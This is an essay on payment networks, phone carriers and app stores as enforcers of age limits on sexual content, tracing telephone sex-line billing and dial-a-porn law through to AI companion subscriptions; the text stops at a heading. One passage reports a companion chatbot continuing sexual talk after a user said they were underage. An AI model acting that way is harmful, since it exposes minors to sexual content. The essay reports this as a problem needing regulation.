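# Payment Firms and App Stores as Enforcers: From Sex-Line Billing to AI Companion Services

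## How payment firms and app stores stand between a companion service and its users

An AI companion service is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or character for ongoing personal conversation, sometimes sexual. Its customers usually pay through a bank, a card network such as Visa, or the app store on their phone. These payment intermediaries collect money on the seller's behalf, and people who want to control the sale of sexual material have long turned to them for help. Between 1987 and 1991, the large American long-distance carriers stopped billing for telephone sex lines. In 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub. A proposal for Visa's 2026 shareholder meeting called for the company to report on how its systems might facilitate AI-generated child abuse material and deepfake pornography, according to Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are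 being pulled into AI accountability debates*.

Legislators now want companion services to keep minors away from sexual conversation, and payment firms and app stores are obvious candidates to enforce this. Whether they can depends on what information each has and on what "age" and "consent" mean in a given rule.

### What a companion service sells

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, opened an inquiry into AI companion products in September 2025. Its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* describes software that simulates human conversation and relationships, mostly by text, with a persona the user can typically customise. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. They tested five popular ones: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu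 and Nomi.

All five apps let new users start chatting before paying, then earn money in several ways. Users can subscribe to unlock features such as image generation or more characters. They can also buy credits, an in-app currency, to spend on smaller things, from clothes for the character to better AI-generated content. Some apps carry advertising, and HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the tester opened a chat. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, combines all of these. In March 2026 the price tracker App Pricing Lab recorded a $9.99 subscription in Character.AI's iPhone app, along with packs of credits called Charms from $0.99. On the app's Google Play page, the company told a complaining user that advertisements "help keep it free". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) points out that revenue under this model follows engagement, so companies benefit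 from keeping even users who never pay in conversation.

Many of those users are minors. In a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The FTC worries that companions may draw children into obscene role-play and that children will confide private information to a product that talks like a friend. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes a young user who told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, after which the chatbot continued with sexual language.

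### One $9.99 subscription, two routes

Suppose a user pays $9.99 by card for a month's subscription on a companion service's website. The OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the US regulator of national banks, describes how such a payment works. A payment processor, which handles card payments for sellers under a bank's licence, passes the card details to the acquirer, the bank that holds the seller's card account and answers to the card network for the seller's conduct. The acquirer sends a request through the network to the issuing bank, which gave the user the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns along the same path while the user waits. If it approves, the issuing bank later pays the acquirer through the network and bills the user, and the acquirer pays the service.

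Suppose the same user subscribes inside the service's iPhone app. The app store authenticates the user, charges the payment method on their store account, takes a commission, and passes the rest to the service. Apple's terms create a contract between the buyer and Apple, even when a third party supplies the content. Under Apple's *Exhibits to Schedule 2 and 3* (2024), developers appoint an Apple company as their agent or "commissionaire" to market the app and deliver it to users. If the payment method is a card, the payment still goes through the whole card chain, but with the store in the seller's place.

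| Firm | What it can see of the sale | What it knows of the user's age | How it can stop the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion service | The account and the conversations | Whatever it asks for or checks | Refuse or close the account |
| Processor and acquirer | The website and the type of business (card route only) | Nothing, unless the service tells them | Close the seller's card account |
| Card network | Seller's name, place, category and the amount | Nothing | Make the acquirer correct or drop the seller |
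| Issuing bank | The same label, on its customer's statement | The account holder's date of birth | Decline the charge |
| App store (in-app route only) | The app, its age rating, the item and its price | The age on the store account | Block the purchase or remove the app |

The card network has the widest reach of these firms but is among those that know least about what is sold. Visa states on its website, in *Combatting illegal activity*, that it has no "visibility into the specific goods or services sold with each transaction". Under its *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025), it receives the seller's name (up to 25 characters), location and merchant category code, a four-digit number for the seller's type of business. Code 5967 covers adult content, including website subscriptions and "audio-text", the modern trade name for recorded or live talk by telephone. Visa places that code in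 its highest risk tier, together with gambling, pharmacies and dating. According to *What You Need to Know about VIRP Updates* (Feebeck, 2026), an article for the compliance firm LegitScript, Visa now also requires 5967 for AI-generated adult content, and a seller that uses another code risks enforcement.

That answers the question for a site that sells AI-generated pornography, but its effect is less clear for a service that advertises friendship and whose characters turn sexual in some conversations. Visa's manual also has codes for ordinary digital goods, and a single subscription that covers both friendly and sexual chat is billed under the same code every month, whatever the user and the character talked about.

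Bank statements can show even less about in-app purchases. Visa lets an online marketplace list only its own name on a charge, so the statement may show $9.99 to the app store without naming the companion service. The store knows more because it hosts the app and lists its rating and prices, but it does not receive the conversations, which run on the service's own computers.

A card payment request does not include the user's age. The issuing bank has the account holder's date of birth, but when it authorises a payment it checks the state of the account, such as whether the card is over its limit or has been reported stolen. The app store has an age on file, often one the user typed in, and Texas has passed a law requiring stores to check it. The companion service could find out more about a user's age than the bank or the app store if it chose to. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared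 six romantic AI platforms and found that the Chinese ones used real-name checks to identify suspected minors, while the English-language ones offered only minimal, declared safeguards.

The two routes also differ in who can stop a sale. Visa acts through the acquirer, which must terminate an adult-content seller that cannot or will not comply, and Visa can penalise an acquirer that supervises its sellers badly. An app store can act alone by removing an app, which also prevents new downloads by people who would never have paid. Parents can also block downloads through a phone's store settings, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, tells them how to do this for Character.AI.

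### Four matters under "age and consent"

People who call on a firm to check "age and consent" may mean any of four things, and being able to check one often doesn't enable the firm to check another.

A companion service can estimate a user's age by asking for a selfie and running software on it, one of the methods described in *AI companion and chatbot app age assurance regulations* (Chen, 2026), an article for the identity-checking company Persona. The software may estimate that the user is about 15, but it cannot establish whether the user's mother knows about the account.

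Parental consent needs its own evidence, separate from proof of age. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) examined 14 platforms and found that five had an "underage mode" in which a guardian can restrict adult content with a password. The password does not prove that the person who set it is a parent, and it gives no evidence of the child's age. A parent's consent would make no difference under the GUARD Act, a bill that a US Senate committee approved in April 2026. The bill would bar companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18 and, as Chen notes, has no mechanism for parental consent.

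Depicted-person consent is the agreement of a real person shown in sexual material to its making and sale. Visa's rules for adult content focus on this consent, requiring acquirers to ensure that sellers keep records showing that everyone depicted is of legal age and took part willingly. These records don't cover buyers, so a site could keep flawless records for every performer and still sell to a 14-year-old. On a companion service, this consent applies when a character copies a real person, since a wholly invented character involves no one whose consent a firm could record. Hwb warns that some Character.AI users make copies of real people.

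Payer authorisation, finally, is the agreement of the person who gets the bill. This is the check that payment systems do best. Apple's *Digital Services Act, Article 14 (5)*, a summary of its store terms, refers to the authentication that in-app purchases require, and card issuers have departments for catching stolen numbers. But confirming that a payment is authorised doesn't confirm the payer's age. The OCC handbook explains that a gift card carries a number instead of a name, so anyone can use it. A 15-year-old who spends a gift card on a companion subscription has validly authorised the payment, and the issuer has no reason to object.

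If a child pays for a companion service with a father's credit card, the father can dispute the charge as unauthorised within 60 days of receiving the statement. A successful dispute produces a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller, but the child may have talked with the companion for weeks by then.

### When a chokepoint works

A chokepoint is a firm, or a small group of firms, that most sellers must go through, so its rules bind them all. It can work as an enforcer only if sellers have no easy substitute for it, and if it can see the conduct the rule forbids and has a reason to act.

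A few firms dominate card payments. Visa and Mastercard are the dominant networks, and the OCC says a small group of large banks handles most of the acquiring. But according to its handbook, these banks compete so hard on price that sellers can change processors "virtually overnight". An acquirer that drops a seller on its own initiative may therefore only send the business to a rival. This is displacement, the movement of sellers or users to another route when one closes. A network rule is harder to escape because it also applies at the next bank.

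Some sellers respond by giving a false description of their business or by running their charges through another company's card account, which the OCC calls factoring. Visa says that acquirers' corrections and terminations of non-compliant sellers rose fivefold between 2020 and 2024, helped by AI tools that detect such concealment. Visa publishes no starting figure, so the increase is evidence that it is looking harder and finding more, but doesn't show how much still goes undetected.

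App stores are fewer still, but the web is a ready substitute for them. ChatGPT, though not primarily a companion product, is sold through both. OpenAI's *How do I avoid being charged twice if I subscribe to ChatGPT* explains that customers can subscribe through Apple, Google or OpenAI's own site, and that whichever one made the sale manages the subscription. If a companion service sells the same way, a user whom the store turns away can pay by card in a browser.

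For companion services, the hardest condition to meet is that the enforcer can see the conduct. Someone checking a video site can open a film and ask for the paperwork on the people in it. A companion's conversations are private and are created only as a user chats. An acquirer's reviewer can open a test account to see what a character will say, but that won't show who will chat with the character later.

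Acquirers act mostly for financial reasons. If a seller goes bankrupt owing chargebacks, its acquirer must pay them, and the OCC warns that such losses can exhaust a bank's capital within days. The networks' fines give acquirers another reason to avoid sellers that attract disputes. But an underage subscriber who likes the service and pays with their own money does not dispute the charges. Unless a law or network rule imposes a cost on that sale, the acquirer earns its fee and has no financial reason to look further.

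Card networks and banks need a payment to act on. A user on a free tier supplies no card number, so the issuing bank has no charge to decline. The service can instead earn money from advertisers by showing that user ads. An app store can refuse to distribute the app, but the user can still reach the service's website.

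## Phone carriers stop billing for sex lines, 1987 to 2002

Callers to the telephone sex lines of the 1980s paid for every call, usually through the phone company, which put the charge on the household's monthly bill and passed a share to the seller. Phone companies call this service billing and collection. A phone company could cut off a sex line's income by withdrawing the service, while leaving the line connected. By May 1991, the three largest American long-distance carriers were all refusing to provide it to sellers of sexual messages.

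Sellers used 976 numbers, which local phone companies ran, and 900 numbers, which long-distance carriers ran and which worked nationwide. Pacific Bell, a local company in California, opened its 976 service in September 1983, according to *Decision 91-03-021* (1991), a ruling by the state's telephone regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The 900 service began in 1980 for opinion polls, added recorded entertainment in 1982 and became interactive in 1987. By December 1987, sexual messages, which newspapers and lawmakers called dial-a-porn, accounted for more than 60% of 976 revenue in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Firms Must Offer Blocking of Pay Services*.

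On a 976 call, the local phone company collected the seller's price, kept its own share and paid out the rest. A 900 call usually involved one more firm. In an April 1989 contract in the files of the US election regulator (FEC, 1991), MCI agreed to bill callers to a telemarketing company's 900 numbers, and it did so through the callers' local phone companies. Both kinds of call were charged to the account holder, no matter who in the household had dialled.

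The lawyer Sherry Bellamy told an MIT seminar in November 1988 that parents had called Representative Bliley of Virginia after their children ran up bills on sex lines (notes compiled by Kosloff, *Dial Entertainment*, 1988). Employers complained to Bliley too, because they could not stop their staff from calling.

### AT&T, Sprint and MCI

AT&T told reporters in 1991 that it had not billed for adult lines since 1987, though its public announcement came slightly later. On 15 January 1988, United Press International reported that AT&T would stop paying the companies, known as sponsors, that placed messages on its 900 service. The Los Angeles Times carried the story as *'Dial-It' Calls Lose AT&T Rebate*. Sponsors had paid $250 to set up a message and received 2 to 5 cents a call. AT&T's vice-chairman, Charles Marshall, said, "We're especially troubled by reports that children can reach these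 messages."

The rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, barred AT&T from refusing 900 service to some customers because of what they said. AT&T therefore ended the payments for every sponsor, including those offering sports results and consumer tips, according to Disch's *AT&T Acts to End Phone-Sex Services* in *Christianity Today*. Frank Ovaitt, AT&T's director of public relations, said "We're not censors" and that the company did not monitor calls.

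AT&T steered its other sponsors towards alternatives such as Premium Billing, a service the FCC did not regulate. AT&T collected the price the sponsor set from callers and took a fee. Because AT&T sold this service by private contract, it could choose its customers. Andrea West, an AT&T product manager, told the MIT seminar that this gave the company some leverage to keep "undesirable" programmes off its numbers. She admitted that some of this might look like censorship.

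Sprint began offering 900 service in 1989. A spokeswoman said in 1991 that the company had never billed for calls giving an "explicit or implicit description of sexual conduct". It did bill for "romance" lines until late 1991.

MCI kept its adult customers longest. The guidelines it announced in December 1990 still allowed adult services, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MCI Tells of 900 Service Rules* (1990). MCI would screen programmes and advertisements in advance and, where it could, put adult services on a single prefix so that customers could block them together. On 6 May 1991, it said it would stop billing for sex lines. The new policy covered programmes and advertisements, recorded or live, "that offer sexual stimulation or sexual arousal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *MCI Will Stop Handling Billing for Phone Sex Lines*.

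MCI could apply that wording by listening to a recording or reading an advertisement, without knowing anything about the caller, and the policy treated adults and minors alike. All three carriers refused to bill for any service in the category, rather than making billing conditional on an age check or a parent's consent.

### Carrying a call and billing for it

The carriers could refuse to bill for sex lines because the law treated billing differently from carrying the calls. A long-distance company was a common carrier, so the Communications Act of 1934 required it to provide communication service on reasonable request and barred it from discriminating unreasonably in that service or in services "in connection with" it. It could refuse to carry sexual messages that were obscene or otherwise illegal, but the courts protected sexual speech that was merely indecent.

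In 1986 the FCC ruled that billing by a local phone company for a long-distance carrier was "a financial and administrative service" outside its common-carrier duties. In April 1989 FCC staff reached the same conclusion about AT&T's Premium Billing. A carrier could therefore connect a sex line's calls and charge the seller for carrying them, but leave the seller to collect from callers some other way.

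Sprint openly used this distinction. On 24 September 1991 it announced that it would stop billing for most of its 900-number customers while continuing to carry their calls. It said that it could not legally deny service to anyone because of a message's content, and that denying billing appeared to be its "only legal recourse" against misuse of its network. Mical Communications, which ran romance lines, sued with two other companies. The dispute reached the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Mical Commc'ns, Inc. v. Sprint Telemedia, Inc* (1993).

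Mical argued that Sprint had always sold transport and billing as one package and that no other way of collecting from 900 callers had worked. In Mical's view, billing was therefore a service "in connection with" the call, and Sprint could not refuse to provide it because of what was said on the line. Sprint replied that a service does not fall under the Act merely because a carrier has usually provided it alongside calls. The district judge had agreed with Sprint that the Act did not cover billing. The appeals court found the statute ambiguous, noted that the FCC had a pending petition on the same question, and told the district court to wait for the FCC's answer, leaving the question open in July 1993.

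### Pacific Bell tries to disconnect its customers

Pacific Bell tried to remove the sex lines from its network, and spent years in front of regulators and judges. Its original 976 terms required it to disconnect sellers of "lewd, lascivious, filthy, indecent, or obscene" messages once a court ordered it to. It threatened Sable Communications, a large seller, under these terms, and Sable sued. In December 1984 Pacific Bell also threatened to cut off Carlin Communications, saying its terms did not allow live programmes. Carlin complained to the California Public Utilities Commission (1987) that the company was really objecting to content. In January 1987 the commission struck out the terms on lewd and indecent messages, but in December it agreed with Pacific Bell about live lines.

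Pacific Bell then tried a less direct method, adopting a written policy of asking district attorneys in Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco and Sacramento to enforce the state's obscenity law against dial-a-porn. It did this so that a state regulation, Rule 31, would require it to disconnect Sable if a magistrate found probable cause to believe that Sable was using its phone lines illegally.

In December 1987 Judge A. Wallace Tashima ruled in Los Angeles that the state could not use Rule 31 to shut down sexual messages. Officials could prosecute sellers for obscenity or set up a permit system with proper safeguards, but they could not shut the messages down on a magistrate's preliminary finding. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision in 1989. Judge Browning wrote that complaining to the police does not turn a private company into an arm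 of the state, but Pacific Bell had gone further by repeatedly asking officials to start a state procedure that would force it to cut Sable off.

By the time of that appeal, Pacific Bell had changed its argument. In March 1988 it asked the state regulator to let it disconnect dial-a-porn because the association was damaging its reputation (Los Angeles Times, *Pacific Bell Asks State to Let It Cut Off Dial-a-Porn*). In *Resolution No. T-12077* (1988), the California Public Utilities Commission refused to approve official terms based on content but said that a private utility could set its own policy within the law. Within hours, according to Tech Monitor, Pacific Bell asked a federal court to confirm that, as a private business, it had the right to disconnect sellers. In July the commission clarified that it had only mentioned a recent appeals ruling on the subject and had never decided that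 Pacific Bell was free to ban the messages (California Public Utilities Commission, 1988).

### An official's threat and a company's own policy

That ruling concerned Mountain Bell, a local phone company that began carrying Carlin's recordings in Arizona in early 1985. School officials complained that children were calling, and newspaper editorials criticised the company for profiting from the recordings. On 23 May 1985 a deputy county attorney threatened to prosecute Mountain Bell under a state law against distributing sexually explicit material to minors. Six days later the company disconnected Carlin. On 3 June it announced that it would no longer provide 976 service to any seller of "adult entertainment", even if the messages were lawful.

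In *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. the Mountain States Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Judge Sneed (1987) considered the disconnection and the policy separately. He held that the prosecutor's threat made the May disconnection an act of the state, even if Mountain Bell would have cut Carlin off anyway. The disconnection violated the First Amendment because no court had found the messages obscene and the state could not limit adults to what was suitable for children.

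The June policy, however, was lawful. A utility could refuse a class of customers on reasonable business grounds, and Mountain Bell had excluded all adult sellers without singling out Carlin. The company also wasn't using a state power, since private newspapers and broadcasters could refuse lawful pornography but the state could not censor it. Sneed also doubted that ordinary utility law suited a 976 network, which seemed to him more like a small radio station than a telephone call because thousands of callers could hear the same recording at once. That comparison fits a private conversation with a person or a chatbot much less well.

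The judges disagreed about whether a policy adopted under threat could become the company's own. Sneed held that Mountain Bell's motives did not matter, because the ruling now protected the company from official pressure and left it free to decide whether to take Carlin back. Judge Canby dissented, noting that the company had adopted its policy about ten days after the threat, which officials had not withdrawn. He also pointed out that, under Sneed's reasoning, once a seller won a case against official pressure, the phone company's refusal would immediately become a private choice that no court could reverse.

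The facts strongly support Canby's objection, since the policy did what the prosecutor had demanded and more. But the majority's rule allowed a phone company to do voluntarily what an official could not force it to do. The rule also gave Mountain Bell more freedom than the long-distance carriers claimed, because the company could refuse to carry the recordings as well as refuse to bill for them.

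### How far public pressure explains the withdrawals

The evidence that public pressure drove a carrier's decision is strongest for AT&T. Parents and anti-pornography groups had complained to the company, its vice-chairman cited children's access to the lines as the reason for its decision, and it expected to lose money. A caller paid 50 cents per call, of which AT&T kept 45 to 48 cents before its own costs and the sponsor received the rest. AT&T risked losing the call and nearly all of that income by withholding the sponsor's share. Pacific Bell likewise fought to remove the category that brought in most of its 976 revenue.

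Both companies also said they were protecting their names. Terry Mulready, a Pacific Bell vice president, said in 1988 that dial-a-porn was "damaging to our reputation and our business". This motive is hard to separate from public pressure, because the damage came through the same complaints. AT&T, at least, objected to a service that children could reach from any phone in the house, not to sexual material in general. In May 2000 Morality in Media's *AT&T to offer digital porn on cable systems* (2000) attacked the company for a reported deal to carry a hard-core film channel on its cable television systems.

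The law determined what each company could do about the complaints. AT&T stopped its payments by changing its own terms. Pacific Bell faced a similar outcry but spent more than four years trying to disconnect its sellers, which suggests that pressure alone was not enough.

MCI's reasons are less clear. Its executive vice president, Eugene Eidenberg, said the policy would protect consumers and meet the company's legal and regulatory obligations. Five months earlier, MCI had been willing to accept adult services. Federal law was meanwhile moving towards requiring that sexual messages be blocked unless a customer asked for them in writing, and MCI was the only one of the three large carriers still billing for sex lines. Public criticism, legal caution and a wish not to be the last may all have contributed, but MCI cited only consumer protection and its legal duties. The newspaper that reported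 the decision said the carriers had also faced growing criticism for refusing to bill.

Sprint withdrew from more than 90% of the 900-number market in September 1991, mainly because customers had told it that they misunderstood what the calls cost and got poor value. It kept services such as news, stock quotes and weather. According to Bankers' Hotline (1991), a newsletter for banks, the lines Sprint now refused included romance lines, job lines and lines offering information on credit cards. Sprint also capped the price of every 900 call at $15.

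None of the carriers gave unpaid bills as a reason in these announcements. AT&T's contracts already let it remove any 900 charge that a caller disputed or refused to pay, according to its lawyers at Sidley & Austin (1990). Bad debt became important later, when it threatened 900 sellers of every kind.

### The carrier's share of a ten-minute call

Figures from 2002 suggest what a carrier stood to lose. Schwartz (2002), reporting for the Associated Press, gave AT&T's basic rates as 35 cents a minute for transport and 12% of the gross charge for billing. A popular psychic line charged $4.99 a minute. At those rates, a ten-minute call would cost the caller $49.90, of which AT&T would receive $3.50 for transport and about $5.99 for billing, leaving about $40.41.

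| Part of the charge | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's bill | 10 × $4.99 | $49.90 |
| AT&T's transport fee | 10 × $0.35 | $3.50 |
| AT&T's billing fee | 12% of $49.90 | $5.99 |
| Left after AT&T's fees | $49.90 − $9.49 | $40.41 |

AT&T earned $9.49, or 19% of the bill, from a $5.99 billing fee and a $3.50 transport fee. If it stopped billing but kept carrying the call, it would lose only the billing fee, provided the seller found another way to collect. If the seller closed, AT&T would lose both fees. The seller had far more at stake, because if it couldn't collect from callers, it would receive none of its $40.41 and still owe the transport fee.

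If callers made 100 such calls and refused to pay for ten, the unpaid charges would come to $499, while AT&T's billing fees on all 100 calls would come to about $599. AT&T could normally pass the loss back to the seller. But if it had already paid a seller that then disappeared, refusals on 12% of calls would wipe out its billing fees. The 12% figure is an inference from the published rates, since AT&T did not disclose how much of the loss it bore.

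### Where the sex lines went

When MCI withdrew, the *Los Angeles Times* expected sex lines to turn to smaller carriers or do their own billing. Both options existed, and California's regulator noted in March 1991 that a company selling through a 900 number could send callers its own bills or charge their credit cards. An ordinary 800 number could be cheaper than a 900 number for a company that did either.

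Changing carriers was expensive, though. Mical said it had spent $50 million advertising its 900 numbers. Other carriers were apparently still willing to bill for it, but it could not take the numbers with it and would have had to advertise new ones. AT&T spokesman Jim McGann said in 1991 that the sex lines on its network had left when it stopped billing for them, but he did not say where they went. Some probably moved to MCI, the only large carrier still accepting them, but that is a guess from the order of events.

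The effect of MCI's decision on the number of calls is also uncertain. The *Los Angeles Times* forecast that it "could cut deeply" into the business. Ten weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the law requiring customers to request access to sexual messages in writing. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1991) thought this ruling could be fatal to an industry that depended on impulse calls. Any sharp drop in calls in late 1991 therefore could not be attributed to MCI alone.

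Sex lines were still operating in 2002. Schwartz named them among the businesses that would suffer when AT&T stopped billing for 900 calls, and described customers who denied making calls after a spouse saw the bill. If AT&T was still billing for some of them, it had either loosened its policy or failed to keep them out. Albert Angel, whose company ran 900 services for the Weather Channel and state lotteries, said AT&T had not properly screened the companies it contracted with.

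### Unpaid bills end AT&T's 900 billing

A 1992 federal law barred phone companies from cutting off a customer's phone service over unpaid 900 charges. At most, they could block the customer's future 900 calls. The law protected people from charges they had not agreed to, but it also let callers refuse to pay for calls they had made.

AAN's *Bad Debt Rising in Personals Business*, an article by a trade group for alternative newspapers, reports that unpaid charges also hurt sellers of telephone personal ads. It estimated that 900-number sellers and their clients lost more than $200 million a year, though the newspapers had an interest in tougher collection. A newspaper executive said that 2 to 4% of charges normally went unpaid, but that the rate had reached 10% at one paper in Miami. Because these complaints concerned personal ads, they show that the problem extended beyond sex lines.

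Local phone companies, which printed the charges on their bills, also began to withdraw. US West announced it would stop billing for psychic lines. Pactel and Southwestern Bell were introducing a rule to stop billing for charges once 15% of them proved uncollectable. Under that rule, they could have kept billing for a sex line that children called, as long as enough of its charges were paid.

AT&T stopped accepting new 900 billing customers on 1 January 2002 and planned to end the service for everyone on 31 December. Jean Hurt, a spokeswoman, said the decision was primarily financial but that concern about AT&T's image had probably played a part. Angel said that chargebacks, meaning charges billed but never collected, had got "out of control". MCI, which also billed for 900 numbers, said it planned no immediate changes.

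## The federal dial-a-porn rules and the credit card as proof of age

While the phone companies were deciding whether to bill for sex lines, Congress was trying to keep children from calling them. It passed three laws on the subject between 1983 and 1989, and the FCC wrote four sets of rules to carry them out. All four accepted payment by credit card as evidence that a caller was an adult.

### From night-time hours to a total ban

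In May 1983 New York's dial-a-porn numbers received about 800,000 calls a day, ten times as many as the horse-racing results, the next most popular recorded service. The figures come from *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1984), the first of three rulings in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reviewed the FCC's rules. A county official and Representative Bliley had asked the FCC to stop the service, but the agency concluded that federal law did not restrict dial-a-porn. Bliley then proposed a change in the law, which the president signed in December 1983. The new law made it a crime to send obscene or indecent messages by telephone, for commercial purposes, to anyone under 18. A seller had a defence if it used an FCC-approved method to admit only adults.

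In June 1984 the FCC approved two methods. Sellers of live talk could take payment by credit card before the conversation began. Sellers of recordings could operate only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Eastern Time. They could not use the card method because a single number could receive 50,000 calls an hour and had no operator to take card details.

Carlin, the company that also fought Pacific Bell and Mountain Bell, challenged the rules, and in November 1984 the court set them aside. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for restricting protected speech because of its content and to use the least restrictive means that will work. The court accepted that protecting children was a compelling reason. But the rule kept adults from calling during the day and still let children call in the evening, when they needed only about ninety seconds alone with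 a phone. On the West Coast, the permitted hours began at 6 p.m. The FCC had also failed to explain why blocking or access codes would be worse.

The FCC's second rules, in 1985, let sellers choose between card payment and an access code. In 1986 the court set these rules aside for New York's recorded-message network, because the network carried sound in only one direction, so callers could not send a code, and because the FCC had not properly considered making sellers pay for blocking devices in customers' homes.

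The FCC studied the devices, which a child could unplug, and rejected them in 1987. Ameritech, a group of Midwestern phone companies, had commissioned a survey of households with children. More than 70% were interested in a way to block the calls when the question didn't mention a price, but between 3.3% and 5.4% said they would definitely buy it at 75 cents a month. The FCC calculated that if 5% of the 30 million U.S. families with children used a $25 device, the total cost would be $37.5 million. If sellers paid a third of that, each of the hundred or so companies in the business would owe $125,000.

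The 1987 rules kept credit cards and access codes and added a third option, scrambling the message. The Second Circuit finally approved the FCC's approach in *Carlin Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988).

Three months later, Congress replaced age checks with a ban on all obscene or indecent commercial telephone messages, for adults as well as children. Sable, the seller that had sued Pacific Bell, challenged the ban. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on obscene messages, which the First Amendment does not protect, but struck down the ban on indecent ones because it denied adults far more than was necessary to protect children.

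The government had relied on an earlier ruling that let the FCC act against an indecent radio broadcast. The justices answered that a radio listener can come across such material without warning, while a caller has to dial a number to hear it. The government also argued that only a total ban would keep children from hearing the messages, but it had no evidence that children would have got around the 1987 rules.

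### What a seller of indecent messages must do

Congress responded in November 1989 with the Helms Amendment, which is still in force in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 223*. Under section 223(b), selling an obscene message by telephone is a crime whoever hears it, so checking the caller's age is no defence. Selling an indecent message is a crime only if it is available to someone under 18 or to someone who has not consented to it. The indecency offence carries up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, with further fines of up to $50,000 for each day of violation.

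The FCC's regulation, 47 CFR 64.201, sets out how a seller of indecent messages can avoid conviction. According to the text on FindLaw, the seller must first tell the phone company in writing what kind of service it provides, then use one of three methods to keep minors out.

The simplest method is to require payment by credit card before the message begins. The regulation does not require the seller to ask the caller's age or check that the caller is the cardholder.

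A seller can instead require an access code. The caller applies in writing, and the seller must "reasonably" ascertain that the applicant is at least 18 before mailing the code. The seller must also cancel a code immediately if someone reports it lost, stolen or used by a minor. This method at least requires the seller to judge a particular person's age. In 1984 the Second Circuit suggested that mailing the codes might also help keep them from minors, since parents would presumably intercept a code addressed to their child.

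The third method is to scramble the sound so that only a caller with a descrambler can understand it. AT&T had told the FCC about a battery-powered model, costing about $15, that a caller could hold against the earpiece of any phone. Pacific Bell objected that nobody could enforce an age limit on buying one, and that children could use a descrambler an adult had bought. The FCC urged the states to ban sales to minors, but its own regulation did not solve this problem.

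Sellers on certain recorded-message services that the FCC regulated also had to ask the carrier to identify adult calls on the customer's bill. Parents would learn of a call this way only after a child had made it, and the FCC had concluded in 1987 that this labeling would not be enough by itself.

The remaining measure, in section 223(c), requires a phone company that bills for these messages to block them, where technically feasible, on every line whose subscriber has not asked for access in writing. Lawyers called this reverse blocking, because under ordinary blocking a line stayed open until the subscriber asked the company to block it.

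A written request shows that the account holder agreed to open the line, but not who will later pick up the phone. If a father asks for access, his 14-year-old can call too, unless the seller also uses a card, a code or scrambling.

### A duty that a carrier can avoid by not billing

The blocking duty applies only if the carrier "collects from subscribers an identifiable charge" for the message and passes some or all of it to the seller. If a sex line charges $4.99 a minute through the phone bill, the carrier must block it for every subscriber who has not asked for access in writing, but the carrier can connect every call if the line takes credit cards on an ordinary number instead.

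In *Information Providers' Coalition for Defense of the First Amendment v. FCC* (1991), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals said repeatedly that blocking begins only when a seller and a carrier arrange to put the charge on the phone bill. The court added that carriers are private companies and need not provide billing.

A carrier therefore had a reason to stop billing even if it had no objection to the messages. If it kept billing, it had to process written requests, block all other lines and accept a probable fall in calls. It could avoid these requirements by giving up its billing fee, and it could still charge for carrying any remaining calls.

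AT&T's 2002 rates give a rough idea of the trade-off. On a ten-minute call at $4.99 a minute, AT&T received $9.49 if it billed the caller and $3.50 if it only carried the call. Suppose, for illustration, that callers had been making 1,000 such calls and half of them continued after the seller switched to credit cards. The carrier would earn $1,750 (500 × $3.50). To earn as much by billing, it would need about 185 of the original calls to continue under the written-request rule (185 × $9.49 = $1,756), and more to cover the cost of blocking. If few callers were willing to use a card, the carrier would still earn more by billing.

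The statute spares the carrier from having to listen to messages and classify them by letting it rely in good faith on what the seller tells it. It also bars lawsuits against the carrier for restricting access in good faith, although a seller can ask a court to rule that its messages fall outside the law.

The blocking duty cannot explain AT&T's withdrawal, which came first, but it may have influenced MCI's.

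Companion subscriptions sold through an app store work the same way, since the store collects an identifiable charge and passes most of it to the seller. But section 223(c) applies only to common carriers, and section 223 does not treat online services as common carriers.

### The courts uphold written requests

Sellers challenged the Helms Amendment in two appeals courts. They mainly argued that ordinary blocking, available on request, was less restrictive and worked well enough.

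In the Ninth Circuit case, the sellers pointed out that about 29 states offered some form of blocking on request, but conceded that California's system would not stop a child there from calling a sex line in another state. A religious coalition campaigning for tighter rules told the FCC that children made over 70% of all dial-a-porn calls, but the court's decision did not depend on that figure. The judges relied on the limits of the existing blocking systems and on the fact that many parents would ask for blocking only after finding a call on the bill. They upheld both the law and the FCC's rules.

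Better evidence came from New York, where a federal judge suspended nationwide enforcement of the law against indecent messages in August 1990, finding that the state's free blocking service protected children adequately. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in July 1991 in *Dial Information Services Corporation of New York v. Thornburgh*. Blocking had been available in the New York area for more than two years, but customers had used it on only 4% of the 4.6 million residential lines that could reach the adult numbers. A study found that half of the households did not know about either dial-a-porn or blocking.

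These figures show how much the default setting matters. Under New York's system, lines were open by default and 96% stayed open, whereas the Helms Amendment blocked them by default. The figures do not show how many open lines were in homes with children, so they cannot measure how many children the new rule would protect.

The sellers also complained about the cost. The trial judge had found that billing through New York Telephone was generally their most profitable method, and that requiring written requests would lose them customers. The appeals court answered that a system that was cheaper for sellers was no substitute if it failed to keep children out. It also rejected the claim that the law turned phone companies into government censors, because the sellers classified their own messages, adults could hear them on request, and a carrier had to block access only if it chose to bill for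 the sellers.

### How *Paxton* treated *Sable*

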